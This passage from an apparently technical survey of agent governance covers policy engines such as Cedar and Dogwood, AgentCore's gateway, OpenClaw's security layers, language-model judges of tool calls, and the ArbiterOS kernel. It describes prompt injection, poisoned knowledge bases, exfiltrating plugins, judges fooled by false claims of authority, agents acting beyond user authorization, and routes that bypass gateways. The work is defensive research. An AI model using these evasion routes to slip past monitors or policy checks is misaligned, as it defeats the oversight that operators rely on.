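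Zou and colleagues raise the usual objection to in-process checks against this toolkit, but how serious it is depends on the agent. A language model only produces text, so a support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds has no obvious way to rewrite the engine's memory. A coding agent could rewrite it if it can run its own Python in the engine's process, and a malicious plugin could do so in either agent.

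Teams that need more separation can instead use Microsoft's option of running the policy engine as a sidecar, a separate container next to the agent's. The agent's code then can't alter the engine's memory, but it may still be able to take actions the engine hasn't checked.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured how many actions a control checks. They ran the toolkit's policy engine, version 3.7.0, as a gateway between an agent harness called Pi and its tools. They replayed 15 fixed actions while a sensor in the host's kernel recorded what happened. As an ordinary gateway, the engine checked only calls to tools over HTTP and missed calls to tools that ran as local programs. Pi's own in-process policy engine checked both, which is an advantage of working inside the agent.

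Combining the gateway with Pi's permission checks also covered all seven tool calls. The other eight actions still went unchecked, including writing files, starting programs, reading credentials and connecting directly to the network. Pi's in-process engine missed the same kinds of action, so moving the policy engine into or out of the process would not have caught them. Controls in the host's kernel, such as ActPlane, can cover some of them.

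Toyoda and colleagues measured coverage, not the quality of policy decisions, and did not use a language model. In a configuration that blocked all network traffic except through the gateway, the two direct connections failed. A team that chooses a sidecar should add a similar block, because otherwise the agent can open its own connection.

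## Policy languages and cloud gateways: what can be proved

Microsoft's toolkit can apply policies written in Rego, a general-purpose rule language. Amazon Web Services offers a competing service based on Cedar, an open-source language it designed so that policies can be analyzed mathematically.

Suppose a company decides that only John may issue refunds, and only up to $500. For the company to rely on this rule, four claims must be true, and proving one doesn't prove the others.

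| Claim | In the refund example | Evidence for AWS's system |
|---|---|---|
| The engine follows the language's semantics | The engine returns the decision that Cedar's definition requires | Proof for a model of the engine, tests for the production code |
| The rules have a stated property | No refund above $500 satisfies the rules | An analyser can prove this for a given set of rules |
| The rules express what the company meant | $500 is the right limit, and the rule checks the right facts | Human review only |
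| Every action reaches the engine | No refund goes out by another route | No proof; it depends on the installation |

### One rule in two languages

Here is a simplified version of the refund rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when {
  principal.username == "John" &&
  context.amount < 500
};
```

Before the refund tool runs, the application sends the engine a request that specifies the principal (whoever is asking), the action, the resource the action affects, and context such as the amount. The engine evaluates every policy against the request. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) states that Cedar allows a request if and only if it satisfies at least one `permit` policy and no `forbid` policy. A $50 refund from John satisfies the policy above. A $5,000 refund satisfies no `permit` policy, so the engine denies it even though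 no policy mentions large refunds.

The equivalent in Rego looks like this:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action == "issue_refund"
  input.username == "John"
  input.amount < 500
}
```

The engine, usually Open Policy Agent, sets `allow` to true if all three conditions hold and otherwise uses the default. The decisions are the same as in Cedar, but `allow` is only a name the policy author chose. If the author forgets the default line, a $5,000 refund produces no result, and the application has to treat that as a denial. The author must also write any logic that makes prohibitions override permissions. But Rego can also compute more than a yes or no, such as the edited emails in Microsoft's tutorial.

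Both versions would allow a refund of minus $5,000, because that is less than 500. ScopeGate avoided this by requiring amounts of at least zero.

Under Cedar's decision rule, a policy that causes an error doesn't count as satisfied, so an error makes a `permit` policy fail closed but a `forbid` policy fail open. Suppose a policy forbids refunds when a fraud score exceeds 80, and the application sends a request without a score. The `forbid` policy causes an error, so Cedar ignores the policy and John's refund goes ahead. Cedar's validator can catch this mistake in advance, but only if the company's schema correctly lists the score as optional.

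### What AWS has proved about the engine

For each core part of Cedar, AWS writes a short model in Lean, the proof language that Sistla and colleagues used for Tether, and proves theorems about it. (The designers of AgentKernel have left this kind of proof for later.) Slides from a talk by luxas.dev list five of the results:

- The engine allows a request only if some `permit` policy covers it.
- A matching `forbid` policy always overrides a `permit`.
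- The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision.
- The validator is sound, so a policy that passes it won't cause the kinds of error it checks for.
- Evaluation always finishes.

Customers run a separate program that AWS wrote in Rust for speed, not the Lean model. According to Lean's project site, the models are about a tenth the size of the Rust program. AWS generates millions of random inputs and checks that the model and the Rust program give the same output for each.

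This is much better evidence than an ordinary test suite, because the model gives the right answer for any input, including inputs the developers haven't thought of. Random testing can still miss a bug that only a very unusual policy triggers, so the theorems are proved for the model, but the product has only been well tested against it.

Cedar's security documentation also says that users are responsible for writing a schema that correctly describes their data.

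### What an analyser can prove about a set of rules

An analyser can answer questions about every possible request at once. Suppose the company wants to know whether its rule ever allows a refund of $500 or more. The analyser turns the question into a formula:

username = "John" ∧ amount < 500 ∧ amount ≥ 500

The analyser passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or shows that none exist. No amount is both below 500 and at least 500, so the property holds for every request. If the rule had used `<=`, the solver would have found an amount of exactly 500, and the analyser would have returned a $500 refund from John as a counterexample.

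Torlak's framework, SymCert, supports five such analyses. They check whether a set of policies denies everything, whether it allows everything, whether a second set allows everything the first does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets never allow the same request. The refund check is the last kind, because it compares the company's rule with one that permits only refunds of $500 or more.

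Torlak proved in Lean that all five analyses are sound (if the analyser finds no counterexample, none exists) and complete (any counterexample it reports is a request that Cedar would decide as reported). The proofs assume that the solver is correct and that requests and data fit the schema. The proofs took 505 person-hours for the framework and seven more for the five analyses, so adding similar analyses should take little work.

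In three of eight example applications, a demonstration tool based on SymCert found policies that duplicated or overrode others. These are likely mistakes and worth fixing, but they aren't necessarily security holes. The typical query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. Like the engine, AWS's production analyser is a Rust version that AWS tests daily against the Lean original.

### AgentCore's gateway

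Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for hosting agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a gateway between the agent and its remote tools that sends each MCP tool call to a Cedar policy engine before passing it on. The gateway is a separate service, so the engine doesn't share the agent's memory.

The policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Since June, policies have also been able to use results from Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content checks (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026).

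Once a developer attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. This default is safer than the one in Microsoft's toolkit, but it doesn't help if nobody attaches an engine or if the engine stays in `LOG_ONLY` mode, which records decisions without enforcing them.

The gateway also hides tools that the policies would always deny. AWS argues that an agent can't try to call a tool it doesn't know about. That is slightly too strong, since the agent could learn the tool's name from a malicious web page, but the gateway would still deny the call.

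Administrators can write Cedar themselves or describe a rule in English for a language model to turn into a policy. Software then checks the model's draft in two stages. The first compares it with a schema generated from the tools' descriptions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. The second runs Cedar's analyser, which catches policies that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a policy requires a customer to be in both the Gold and Platinum tiers, so it can never permit a refund. Any errors go back to the model, which revises its draft.

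The second stage is optional for policies that administrators add directly. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, schema checks always run, but the analyser rejects overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective policies only in `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS` mode. In `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` mode, AWS accepts any policy that fits the schema.

### A valid rule can be the wrong rule

AWS's refund example contains a small mistake. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the Cedar condition is `< 500`, so John can't refund exactly $500. The analyser would not flag this, because the rule allows some requests and denies others. It could prove that `< 500` and `<= 500` differ, but only if somebody wrote both versions.

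Another of AWS's examples has a more serious problem, because it forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date but takes that date from the tool's input. AWS points out that tool inputs come from the language model, whereas a customer's tier comes from a login token the model can't change. A hijacked agent could therefore request a refund for a two-year-old order and give yesterday as the order date. An analyser could correctly prove that the policy never allows a refund more than 90 days after the *stated* date, and the refund would still go out. The company needs to take the date from its order database, as Mellafe Zuvic recommended for customers' payments.

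English can also be too vague to have one correct translation. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank that caps the total "transferred" in 12 hours. It is unclear from that word whether failed transfers count. AWS's translator counts every attempt, which is the safer choice for a cap but might surprise a customer whose transfers keep failing.

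AWS acknowledges that validation can't confirm that a policy matches its author's intention, and tells the owner of the rules to review the result. Better proof tools won't remove this step. A company could write its intention as a second formal statement and prove that the policy satisfies it, but somebody would then have to check that the second statement matches the intention.

### Actions that never cross the gateway

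AWS says its gateway enforces policies on the tool traffic routed through it, so Cedar's theorems don't apply if an agent's code calls a payment service directly.

AWS itself has added ways for agents to act without going through the gateway. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) announced in November that an agent's code can now search the web without a gateway. Search queries can contain confidential text. AgentCore's managed harness also has built-in file tools, which probably don't go through the gateway because they work inside the agent's own environment. Developers can add hooks to the harness that allow or deny tool calls, but they must then maintain a second set of rules.

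Closing these routes requires the same limits on credentials and network access that other gateways need. Cedar's analyser can't check whether a company has put those limits in place.

AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* presents Rex, which runs scripts in a language with no built-in access to the system. A script can read a file or restart a service only through operations that Rex provides, and Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy. This is a good way to get complete mediation for those scripts, but it doesn't cover anything an agent does through an ordinary shell.

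### Policies that depend on the path

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so by itself it can't prevent the Slack leak in Microsoft's example. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes "policies on paths", which take into account everything the agent has done during its task.

After *i* steps, the agent's path is *P*ᵢ = (*s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ). Each step records its type (a model call, a tool call or a handoff to another agent), its input and its output. A policy *j* is a deterministic function:

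π*ⱼ*(*A*, *P*ᵢ, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here *A* is the agent's identity, *s*\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path, the action's arguments and the shared record, and returns only 0 or 1. Cedar is somewhat more general because it can use the arguments.

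Suppose a bank must keep its advisers, who know about pending mergers, separate from its traders. An advisory agent asks a trading agent for a forecast of a company's share price. The bank allows this only if the advisory agent hasn't opened the merger files. The request is identical whether or not it has, so any rule that uses only the request must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. A path policy also uses the agent's earlier actions, so it can return 0 if the files haven't been opened and 1 if they have.

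A Cedar rule could make the same distinction if trusted software added the history to each request, like the session labels in Microsoft's ACS. Both approaches depend on an accurate history.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the results of several policies into one score:

*v*ᵢ = 1 − ∏*ⱼ*(1 − π*ⱼ*)

Kaptein and colleagues describe this score as the probability of at least one violation, but that is true only if the violations are independent. If a company loads the same policy twice and each copy returns 0.5, the score rises to 0.75 although the risk hasn't changed. Their policy against data leaks also returns the sensitivity of the data divided by the maximum sensitivity, which is a ranking and not really a probability. Neither problem affects rules that return only 0 or 1, and they expect most rules to be of this kind.

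Kaptein and colleagues measure the risk of a whole task using only the score at its final step, which is harder to defend. An agent could email confidential data outside the company and then finish with a harmless calculation. The leak policy would return 0 for that last step, so the task would count as safe. Blocking the email beforehand avoids the problem, but the measure is supposed to help a company decide which risks to block. The paper presents no experiments and assumes complete interception.

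### Dogwood, a deployed version

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar to support rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. AgentCore now supports it. In one of AWS's examples, an agent may transfer money from an account only if it has verified the caller's identity for that account within the past 15 minutes. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the software turns the agent's history into an extra field, and Cedar then makes the decision.

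The history is much shorter than the "whole path" Kaptein and colleagues describe. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition can cover at most the past 24 hours of a single session, and the caller supplies the session ID. A new session starts with an empty history. The identity rule then fails closed, because the agent has to verify the caller again, but a limit of three refunds an hour fails open because the count returns to zero, which AWS warns about. A company that relies on such limits should have software outside the agent's control choose the session IDs.

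Rules that depend on an agent's earlier calls can also fail when the agent makes several calls at once. InfoQ describes three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has finished when the engine checks them. Changing one word makes the rule add up requested transfers instead, and it then denies the third.

Dogwood's main drawback is that Cedar's analyser doesn't support conditions about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company that adds the identity rule can prevent transfers that plain Cedar can't, but it can no longer use the analyser to prove properties of the policy set that contains that rule.

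### EHV and bounded verification

Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV), a design from May 2026, applies policies while the model is generating its output, using a grammar to exclude text that would break a rule. The enforcement code runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can produce cryptographic evidence of which code it is running.

EHV's formal evidence comes from a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a simplified system. It checked 324 distinct states to a depth of eight and found none in which the agent took a forbidden action. This proves the result for the simplified system within those bounds, but not for longer runs or for real code. The check is also very small for a system meant to govern hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

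The hardware evidence could reveal that somebody had replaced the enforcement code, but it can't show that the policy is right. EHV's example is choosing doses for children with cancer. A grammar could keep a dose within a permitted range, but that dose could still be wrong for a particular child.

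## The Layered Governance Architecture, tested on OpenClaw

A Cedar policy can enforce only the limits someone has written into it, but people usually give an agent a sentence or two of instructions instead of a policy. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes having a second language model compare each tool call with those instructions. This judge model is one of four layers in the Layered Governance Architecture (LGA).

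The other three layers are conventional. The operating system restricts all the code an agent runs to certain system calls and folders. When several agents work together, each holds a short-lived token that covers only its current subtask, and the system checks the signature and format of the data they exchange. An append-only log records every tool call with its arguments, result, time and agent, so investigators can later work out what happened.

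Ideally, the judge would check each call against the set of actions the user has authorized. Ge accepts that nobody can list that set for a task described in ordinary language, so the judge estimates whether the call is consistent with the task:

Verify(*a*, *T*) = *J*(ρ(*a*, *T*)) ∈ {ALLOW, BLOCK}

Here *a* is the proposed tool call, *T* is the task, ρ is a template that puts both into a prompt, and *J* is the judge. The prompt requests a verdict and a one-sentence reason. Unlike a content classifier such as Llama Guard, which looks for harmful text, the judge can block an email with harmless text if the user didn't want it sent. In production, low-risk calls such as reading a file could skip the judge.

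### What Ge found in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that usually runs on its user's computer and takes requests through chat services such as Slack, Signal and Discord. It can run shell commands, control a browser, and read and write files. According to TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs*, it first appeared in late 2025 as Clawdbot and now has hundreds of thousands of stars on GitHub. A central program called the Gateway connects the chat services to the agent and its tools. OpenClaw stores its memory in text files on the user's disk, and by default it runs every 30 minutes without waiting for a new request. Users can add skills, which are packages of instructions and code, from a public registry called ClawHub.

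Ge read OpenClaw's source code at commit f014e25, retrieved on 5 March 2026, and rated it against the four layers. The last column of the table comes from OpenClaw's own review of a development version from 27 August (commit 7b624e9de25).

| LGA layer | OpenClaw in March 2026 | Ge's rating | OpenClaw in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Docker containers, off by default | Partial | Still off by default, with more kinds of sandbox available |
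| Judge of tool calls | Written rules in the model's prompt | None | Optional model reviewer for shell commands |
| Limited tokens between agents | Not implemented | None | Scoped credentials for remote workers |
| Append-only log | Log folder that the agent could alter | Partial | Optional message auditing and export to outside monitoring |

The written rules are in a file called `SOUL.md`, which OpenClaw adds to the prompt at every model call. Ge objects that a prompt injection can make the model ignore them, and that robust enforcement needs hard-coded checks. This is a fair criticism of `SOUL.md`, but LGA's judge is also a language model, so it is open to prompt injection too, although it is separate from the agent and software enforces its verdicts.

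The "none" for that layer also looks harsh. OpenClaw's security guide from the spring describes lists of forbidden tools and an allowlist for shell commands, both of which are ordinary code. These checks were optional, and by default OpenClaw ran commands on the user's computer without asking. But the sandbox was also optional, and Ge rated it "partial". If the March code already had these checks, they deserved the same rating.

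Skills are a more serious gap. Each skill declares its own permissions, and Ge found nothing in OpenClaw that compared the declaration with what the skill did when it ran. According to TechTarget, researchers in early 2026 found malicious code in about 17% of the skills on ClawHub.

Adding layers may not be enough to fix OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 470 of the project's security advisories and traced many of them to each part of the program deciding separately what to trust, with no rule that applied to all parts. It recommends that every request carry a record of who started it, so that one policy can determine whether that person or agent may run that command. LGA's layers can be deployed independently and share little of this information. For example, the judge receives the task and the call but not the token that defines what the agent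 may do.

### Changes since March

OpenClaw has changed a great deal since Ge inspected it. TechSpot reported that OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, contained more than 16,000 merged code changes, about half of the project's total. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* describes a newer release.

Most of the new protection is optional. According to OpenClaw, sandboxing and command approvals are off by default, plugins written for its own interface run unsandboxed in the main process, and people who don't trust each other need separate Gateways. ClawHub now scans skills with several tools, but OpenClaw may still install a skill, with a warning, when its scan is pending or out of date. The export to outside monitoring is the closest feature to Ge's append-only log, because a compromised agent can't easily delete a copy on another machine.

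The change closest to LGA's judge is an "auto" mode for shell commands. A command on the allowlist runs immediately. OpenClaw sends most other commands to a reviewer model, which can allow the command once, deny it or refer it to a human. According to OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, a human also takes over if the review fails or, on the Gateway, if the reviewer denies three commands in a row.

OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO*, the post that introduced this mode, lists what the reviewer receives: the command and its arguments, the working directory, the names of environment variables, the host, and a parser's analysis. The list omits the user's request, so the reviewer judges how dangerous a command is, while LGA's judge is supposed to decide whether the command fits the task. In the original post, the reviewer could approve only low-risk commands, but the current documentation also includes medium-risk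 ones.

OpenAI says it secures its persistent agents with sandboxing, automatic review, agent identities and monitoring, which are nearly the same layers as Ge's.

### Five judges and 1,081 tool calls

Ge's experiment tested the judges on 1,081 separate samples, each consisting of a task and a proposed tool call, and did not run OpenClaw. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated the samples in Chinese and then translated them into English. Another design, the kernel-based system Arbiter-K, was tested on OpenClaw.

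In 504 samples, the call fits the task. Another 321 calls result from prompt injection, 136 from false entries that an attacker has planted in the agent's knowledge base (RAG poisoning), and 120 from malicious plugins. In a typical attack sample, the task is to summarize meeting notes and the call downloads a script from evil.com and runs it. Real attackers choose less obvious addresses, so many of these samples are probably easier to detect than real attacks. Only Ge checked the labels, on 108 samples, and agreed with all of them.

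Four of the judges ran on a single consumer graphics card, while GPT-4o-mini ran in OpenAI's cloud. Each cell below gives the Chinese result, then the English result.

| Judge | Injection and poisoning intercepted | False-positive rate | Malicious plugins intercepted | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 95.8% / 94.3% | 27.5% / 29.2% | 86.7% / 83.3% | 0.5 s / 0.5 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% / 97.8% | 37.5% / 37.7% | 99.2% / 80.8% | 0.6 s / 0.7 s |
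| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5% / 95.0% | 34.1% / 23.7% | 77.5% / 77.5% | 2.0 s / 2.2 s |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.2% / 98.5% | 9.7% / 20.1% | 77.5% / 88.3% | 0.9 s / 1.2 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0% / 95.4% | 3.2% / 12.3% | 75.0% / 94.2% | 1.0 s / 1.1 s |

All five judges intercepted between 93.0% and 98.5% of the injection and poisoning calls. Two older kinds of classifier, which test whether one sentence follows from another, intercepted fewer than 10%, so the task seems to need a language model. The judges differed much more in how often they blocked harmless calls. Llama 3.1 8B would block more than a third of an agent's legitimate actions.

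The delays depend partly on settings. When Ge limited Qwen3.5-9B to ten tokens of output, its median delay on the Chinese samples fell from about 2 seconds to 0.3, and its interception rate barely changed.

Ge also tested the judges on 100 attacks from InjecAgent, an independent benchmark. GPT-4o-mini intercepted all of them and Qwen3.5-9B all but one. But each judge received the malicious call without the legitimate work around it. The set also contained no harmless calls, so the test couldn't measure a false-positive rate.

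### Why plugins are harder

Ge defines a plugin as malicious if its operations need permissions it did not declare. The three judges Ge considers reasonably balanced (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3.5-9B) intercepted 75% to 94% of malicious plugin calls. Llama 3.1 8B intercepted 99.2% in Chinese, but it also blocked 87.5% of the harmless plugin calls.

These attacks are harder to detect because the plugin does what the user wanted while also doing something malicious. In one sample, the user wants a summary of some documents. The plugin summarizes them but also sends a copy to an outside address, which is included in its arguments for "telemetry". GPT-4o-mini did worst on Chinese samples in which the plugin set itself up to keep running afterward, intercepting only 47% of them.

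The judge's prompt does not include the permissions the plugin declared, so its verdict on whether the plugin exceeded them is a guess. Ordinary code could check this exactly, given the declaration and a record of the plugin's operations. Ge likewise recommends backing up the judge with the sandbox and checks on declared permissions, but didn't test either against the plugin samples.

The test also makes the attack easier to detect than a real one may be. A real malicious plugin can keep the outside address in its own code, which the judge never reads, much as Eve hid her theft inside a commit script.

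Translation may have inflated the English results too. Ge wrote 40 new malicious plugin samples directly in English, and all three balanced judges intercepted fewer of them than of the translated ones. The drop ranged from 11.7 to 17.5 percentage points, though 40 samples is too few for a precise estimate.

### Two judges in sequence

Ge combined two judges in a cascade to reduce false alarms. Qwen3.5-9B evaluates every call, and a second judge evaluates only the calls that Qwen3.5-9B would block. The software blocks a call only if the second judge would block it too.

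| Second judge | Interception rate (Chinese / English) | False-positive rate (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.9% / 92.6% | 1.9% / 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.6% / 94.7% | 6.0% / 9.7% |

Adding GPT-4o-mini is a good trade-off because it cut the false-positive rate on Chinese samples from 34.1% to 1.9%, while interception fell by less than five percentage points. The version with Qwen2.5-14B has more false alarms but keeps all data on the company's own machines. Ge calculated these rates by combining the judges' earlier verdicts and excluded malicious plugins.

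The cascades had a median delay of 2.7 to 3.0 seconds, which probably overstates the delay in normal use. About half of the test calls were malicious, so most calls went to both judges. If only 1% were malicious, about a third of the Chinese calls and a quarter of the English ones would reach the second judge, and the median would be closer to the 2 seconds that Qwen3.5-9B takes alone.

### All four layers together

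Ge also ran 100 English samples, half of them malicious, through all four layers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The system intercepted 48 of the 50 malicious calls (96%) and blocked 8 of the 50 harmless ones (16%). With only 50 harmless calls, the actual false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. The median delay was about 980 milliseconds, of which the judge took 966.

No layer was a production system. The judge came closest because it used a commercial model that a real deployment could use. The token layer performed real signature and format checks, but not in a working network of agents. The sandbox and the log were prototypes. Ge's design uses containers that filter system calls and restrict file access, but the experiment used `unshare`, a Linux command that gives a process its own view of parts of the system. The design keeps the log in write-once storage, but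 the experiment wrote it to a local file, which anyone with sufficient rights on that machine could delete.

Every block came from the judge, so the run measured how much time the other three layers add (about 18 milliseconds) but not whether they stop attacks. Testing that would have required attacks aimed at those layers, such as a script that tries to escape the sandbox, an agent that presents a stolen token, or a process that tries to erase the log.

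### Why most blocked calls would be harmless

The benchmark contains slightly more malicious calls than harmless ones, but in real use nearly all calls are harmless, so a larger share of the blocked calls would be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 100 are malicious. At its Chinese rates, the cascade with GPT-4o-mini would block about 92 of the malicious calls and 1.9% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or about 188. Only 33% of the 280 blocked calls would be malicious. At the English rates, it would block about 93 malicious calls and 663 harmless ones, so only 12% of the blocked calls would be malicious.

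In general, if a share π of all calls is malicious, the share of blocked calls that are malicious is:

(IR × π) / (IR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

IR is the interception rate and FPR is the false-positive rate. When attacks are rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Raising the cascade's Chinese interception rate from 91.9% to 100% would only increase that share from 33% to 35%. For half of all blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

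| Judge | 1% malicious (Chinese / English) | 5% malicious (Chinese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.3% / 4.7% | 34.8% / 20.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.7% / 7.3% | 60.5% / 29.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then Qwen2.5-14B | 13.9% / 9.0% | 45.6% / 33.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, then GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% / 12.3% | 71.8% / 42.1% |

Early in the paper, Ge mistakenly gives 22.7% as the figure for the best local judge. That figure belongs to GPT-4o-mini, which runs in the cloud. The best local judge, Qwen2.5-14B, reaches only 9.3%. GPT-4o-mini's 22.7% falls inside the cascade's range of 12% to 33% only because that range covers two languages. Within each language, the cascade does better than GPT-4o-mini alone.

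Even these figures may be too favorable to GPT-4o-mini, because it generated the harmless samples and may classify them correctly more often than it would a real user's harmless calls. Ge points out that Qwen3.5-9B, from a different company, intercepted about as many attacks, which is decent evidence that GPT-4o-mini had no large advantage in catching them. But Ge can't rule out an advantage on false positives, which matter most to this calculation.

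The 1% rate is an assumption. Someone who installs ClawHub skills without checking them might face a higher rate, and most users probably face a much lower one.

### A judge in daily use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar judge that works in two stages. A model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, then reasons at length only about the calls it flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the judge's false-positive rate was 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. At these rates, about two thirds of blocks would be correct if 1% of calls were harmful, but only about 17% would be correct if 0.1% were. Even a much better judge would therefore block mostly harmless calls when attacks are rare enough.

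In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified a command as dangerous but treated weak evidence as proof that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwrite the history of a shared code repository.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a block. Ge suggests having people review doubtful blocks or undoing actions automatically. Human review may work badly if two thirds or more of the alarms are false, since people soon stop reading them. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the judge blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests rejected it only about 5% of the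 time. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than in their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the gap is very large.

Claude Code instead returns the block to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. A human takes over after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This seems a better way to use an imperfect judge than Ge's human review, although it also lets a hijacked agent try several times.

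### Attackers who adapt

Ge assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the judge and doesn't adjust to its verdicts. As a small check, Ge wrote 30 samples designed to evade a judge. GPT-4o-mini intercepted 50% of them, and Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen2.5-14B each intercepted 63%. The judges still caught at least 80% of attacks disguised as part of the task, but only 30% to 50% of those that falsely claimed authority. Thirty samples are not enough for a precise rate, but the drop from over 90% is too large to dismiss.

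Claude Code's judge has some protection against persuasion because it receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the contents of web pages and files, which could contain arguments for approval. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested this judge with synthetic attacks on recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

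Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each repeated ten times, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the judge switched on. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without a judge, so the models' resistance accounts for nearly all of that result.

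## ArbiterOS and Arbiter-K: the model proposes and a kernel decides

In Ge's architecture, a second language model makes the final decision on whether a tool call fits the task. ArbiterOS, a design that Xu and colleagues published in October 2025, leaves the final decision to a rule-based program called the kernel. The language model can propose any action, but the action runs only if the kernel allows it. The 2025 paper is a proposal with no experiments. Four of its five authors later worked on Arbiter-K, a prototype from April 2026 that has test results.

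### An untrusted processor

Xu and colleagues compare an agent to a computer in which the language model is the processor, the context window is the working memory and the tools are the peripherals. The comparison is most useful for showing how the model differs from an ordinary processor. The model may give different results for the same instruction, and errors are part of its normal operation. Its instructions are sentences, so a small change in wording can change the result. Its internal state is mostly opaque, and its vendor keeps replacing it with new versions.

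The working memory is unreliable too. A model may give less weight to text in the middle of a long context, and its summaries of older messages can lose or invent facts. Xu and colleagues call this "cognitive corruption" and want the kernel to treat summarizing as a risky operation, though most harnesses treat it as routine.

Earlier agent operating systems, such as AIOS, used the same analogy for a different purpose. Their kernels allocate resources among many agents, much as Kubernetes does for programs in a data center, and treat each agent as a black box. A governing kernel instead checks the steps inside one agent. The two are compatible, and a company with a thousand agents might want both. But a scheduling kernel alone would not stop the bad $5,000 refund, because it does not check the steps that lead to it.

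### Who places the checks

Xu and colleagues complain that existing platforms leave developers to decide where to put the checks. In OpenAI's AgentKit, a visual tool for building agents, the developer drags a "Guardrail" or "Approval" node into the workflow. The Microsoft and Google frameworks also rely on code that the developer has to add. The complaint is fair, and later audits by Mellafe Zuvic and by Dantuluri and Sundi supported it.

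In ArbiterOS, every step in a workflow has a declared type, such as GENERATE when the model writes something or TOOL_CALL when a tool runs. After each step, control returns to the kernel, which checks the proposed next step against the policies before allowing it. One policy might forbid a TOOL_CALL after a GENERATE unless a VERIFY step comes between them. If a developer forgets the VERIFY step, the kernel blocks the tool call instead of letting it run unchecked.

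Developers still have to declare the types, write the policies and decide what VERIFY checks. In ArbiterOS-alpha, a package that adds this kind of governance to LangGraph, the developer labels each function with its instruction type and adds each policy by hand, so the rules presumably don't apply to a function without a label. ArbiterOS's *Policy Architecture* describes the "think then verify" rule as a check on the previous instruction. If the package implements it that way, a workflow could satisfy the rule by reformatting the model's text before the tool call, without verifying anything. Checking the whole workflow before it starts could catch this, but the documentation lists that feature as still to do, along with rate limits and budget rules.

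So ArbiterOS mostly shifts the developer's responsibility rather than removing it. This still helps because a security team can read one set of policies more easily than it can search every workflow for missing nodes. Kaptein and colleagues find that work in this area, including ArbiterOS, lacks both concrete policies tied to regulations and a way to add up risk across all of an organization's agents.

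### Would a better model make the kernel unnecessary?

Xu and colleagues argue that it wouldn't, because some requirements don't depend on how well the model reasons. In one example, an agent writing a market report requests sales figures from a server that is down. It passes the error page along, and the finished report describes a "503 Service Unavailable" in the sales data. With a kernel, a VERIFY step detects that the reply has the wrong form, and a FALLBACK step fetches saved figures instead. Spending limits and audit records also have to work whatever the model does.

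So the kernel is useful even with a perfect model, though ordinary error handling would also have fixed the market report. The paper's other motivation is weaker because it cites a success rate of only 30% for leading agents on real-world tasks, and agents have improved a lot since then.

Xu and colleagues hope their design will make it possible to prove how the kernel behaves. They accept that nobody can prove a language model's reasoning correct, but the kernel is an ordinary program with explicit rules. A company could use a model checker to prove that no payment runs unless a transaction-limit check has passed immediately before it. This would be valuable, but as with Cedar, the proof would not cover whether the limit is right or whether every payment reaches the kernel.

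They also require the model's output to fit a fixed structure, so it counts as data and never as a command. They concede that an attacker can still get the model to put a malicious value in a valid field, such as a refund amount.

### Arbiter-K's instruction set

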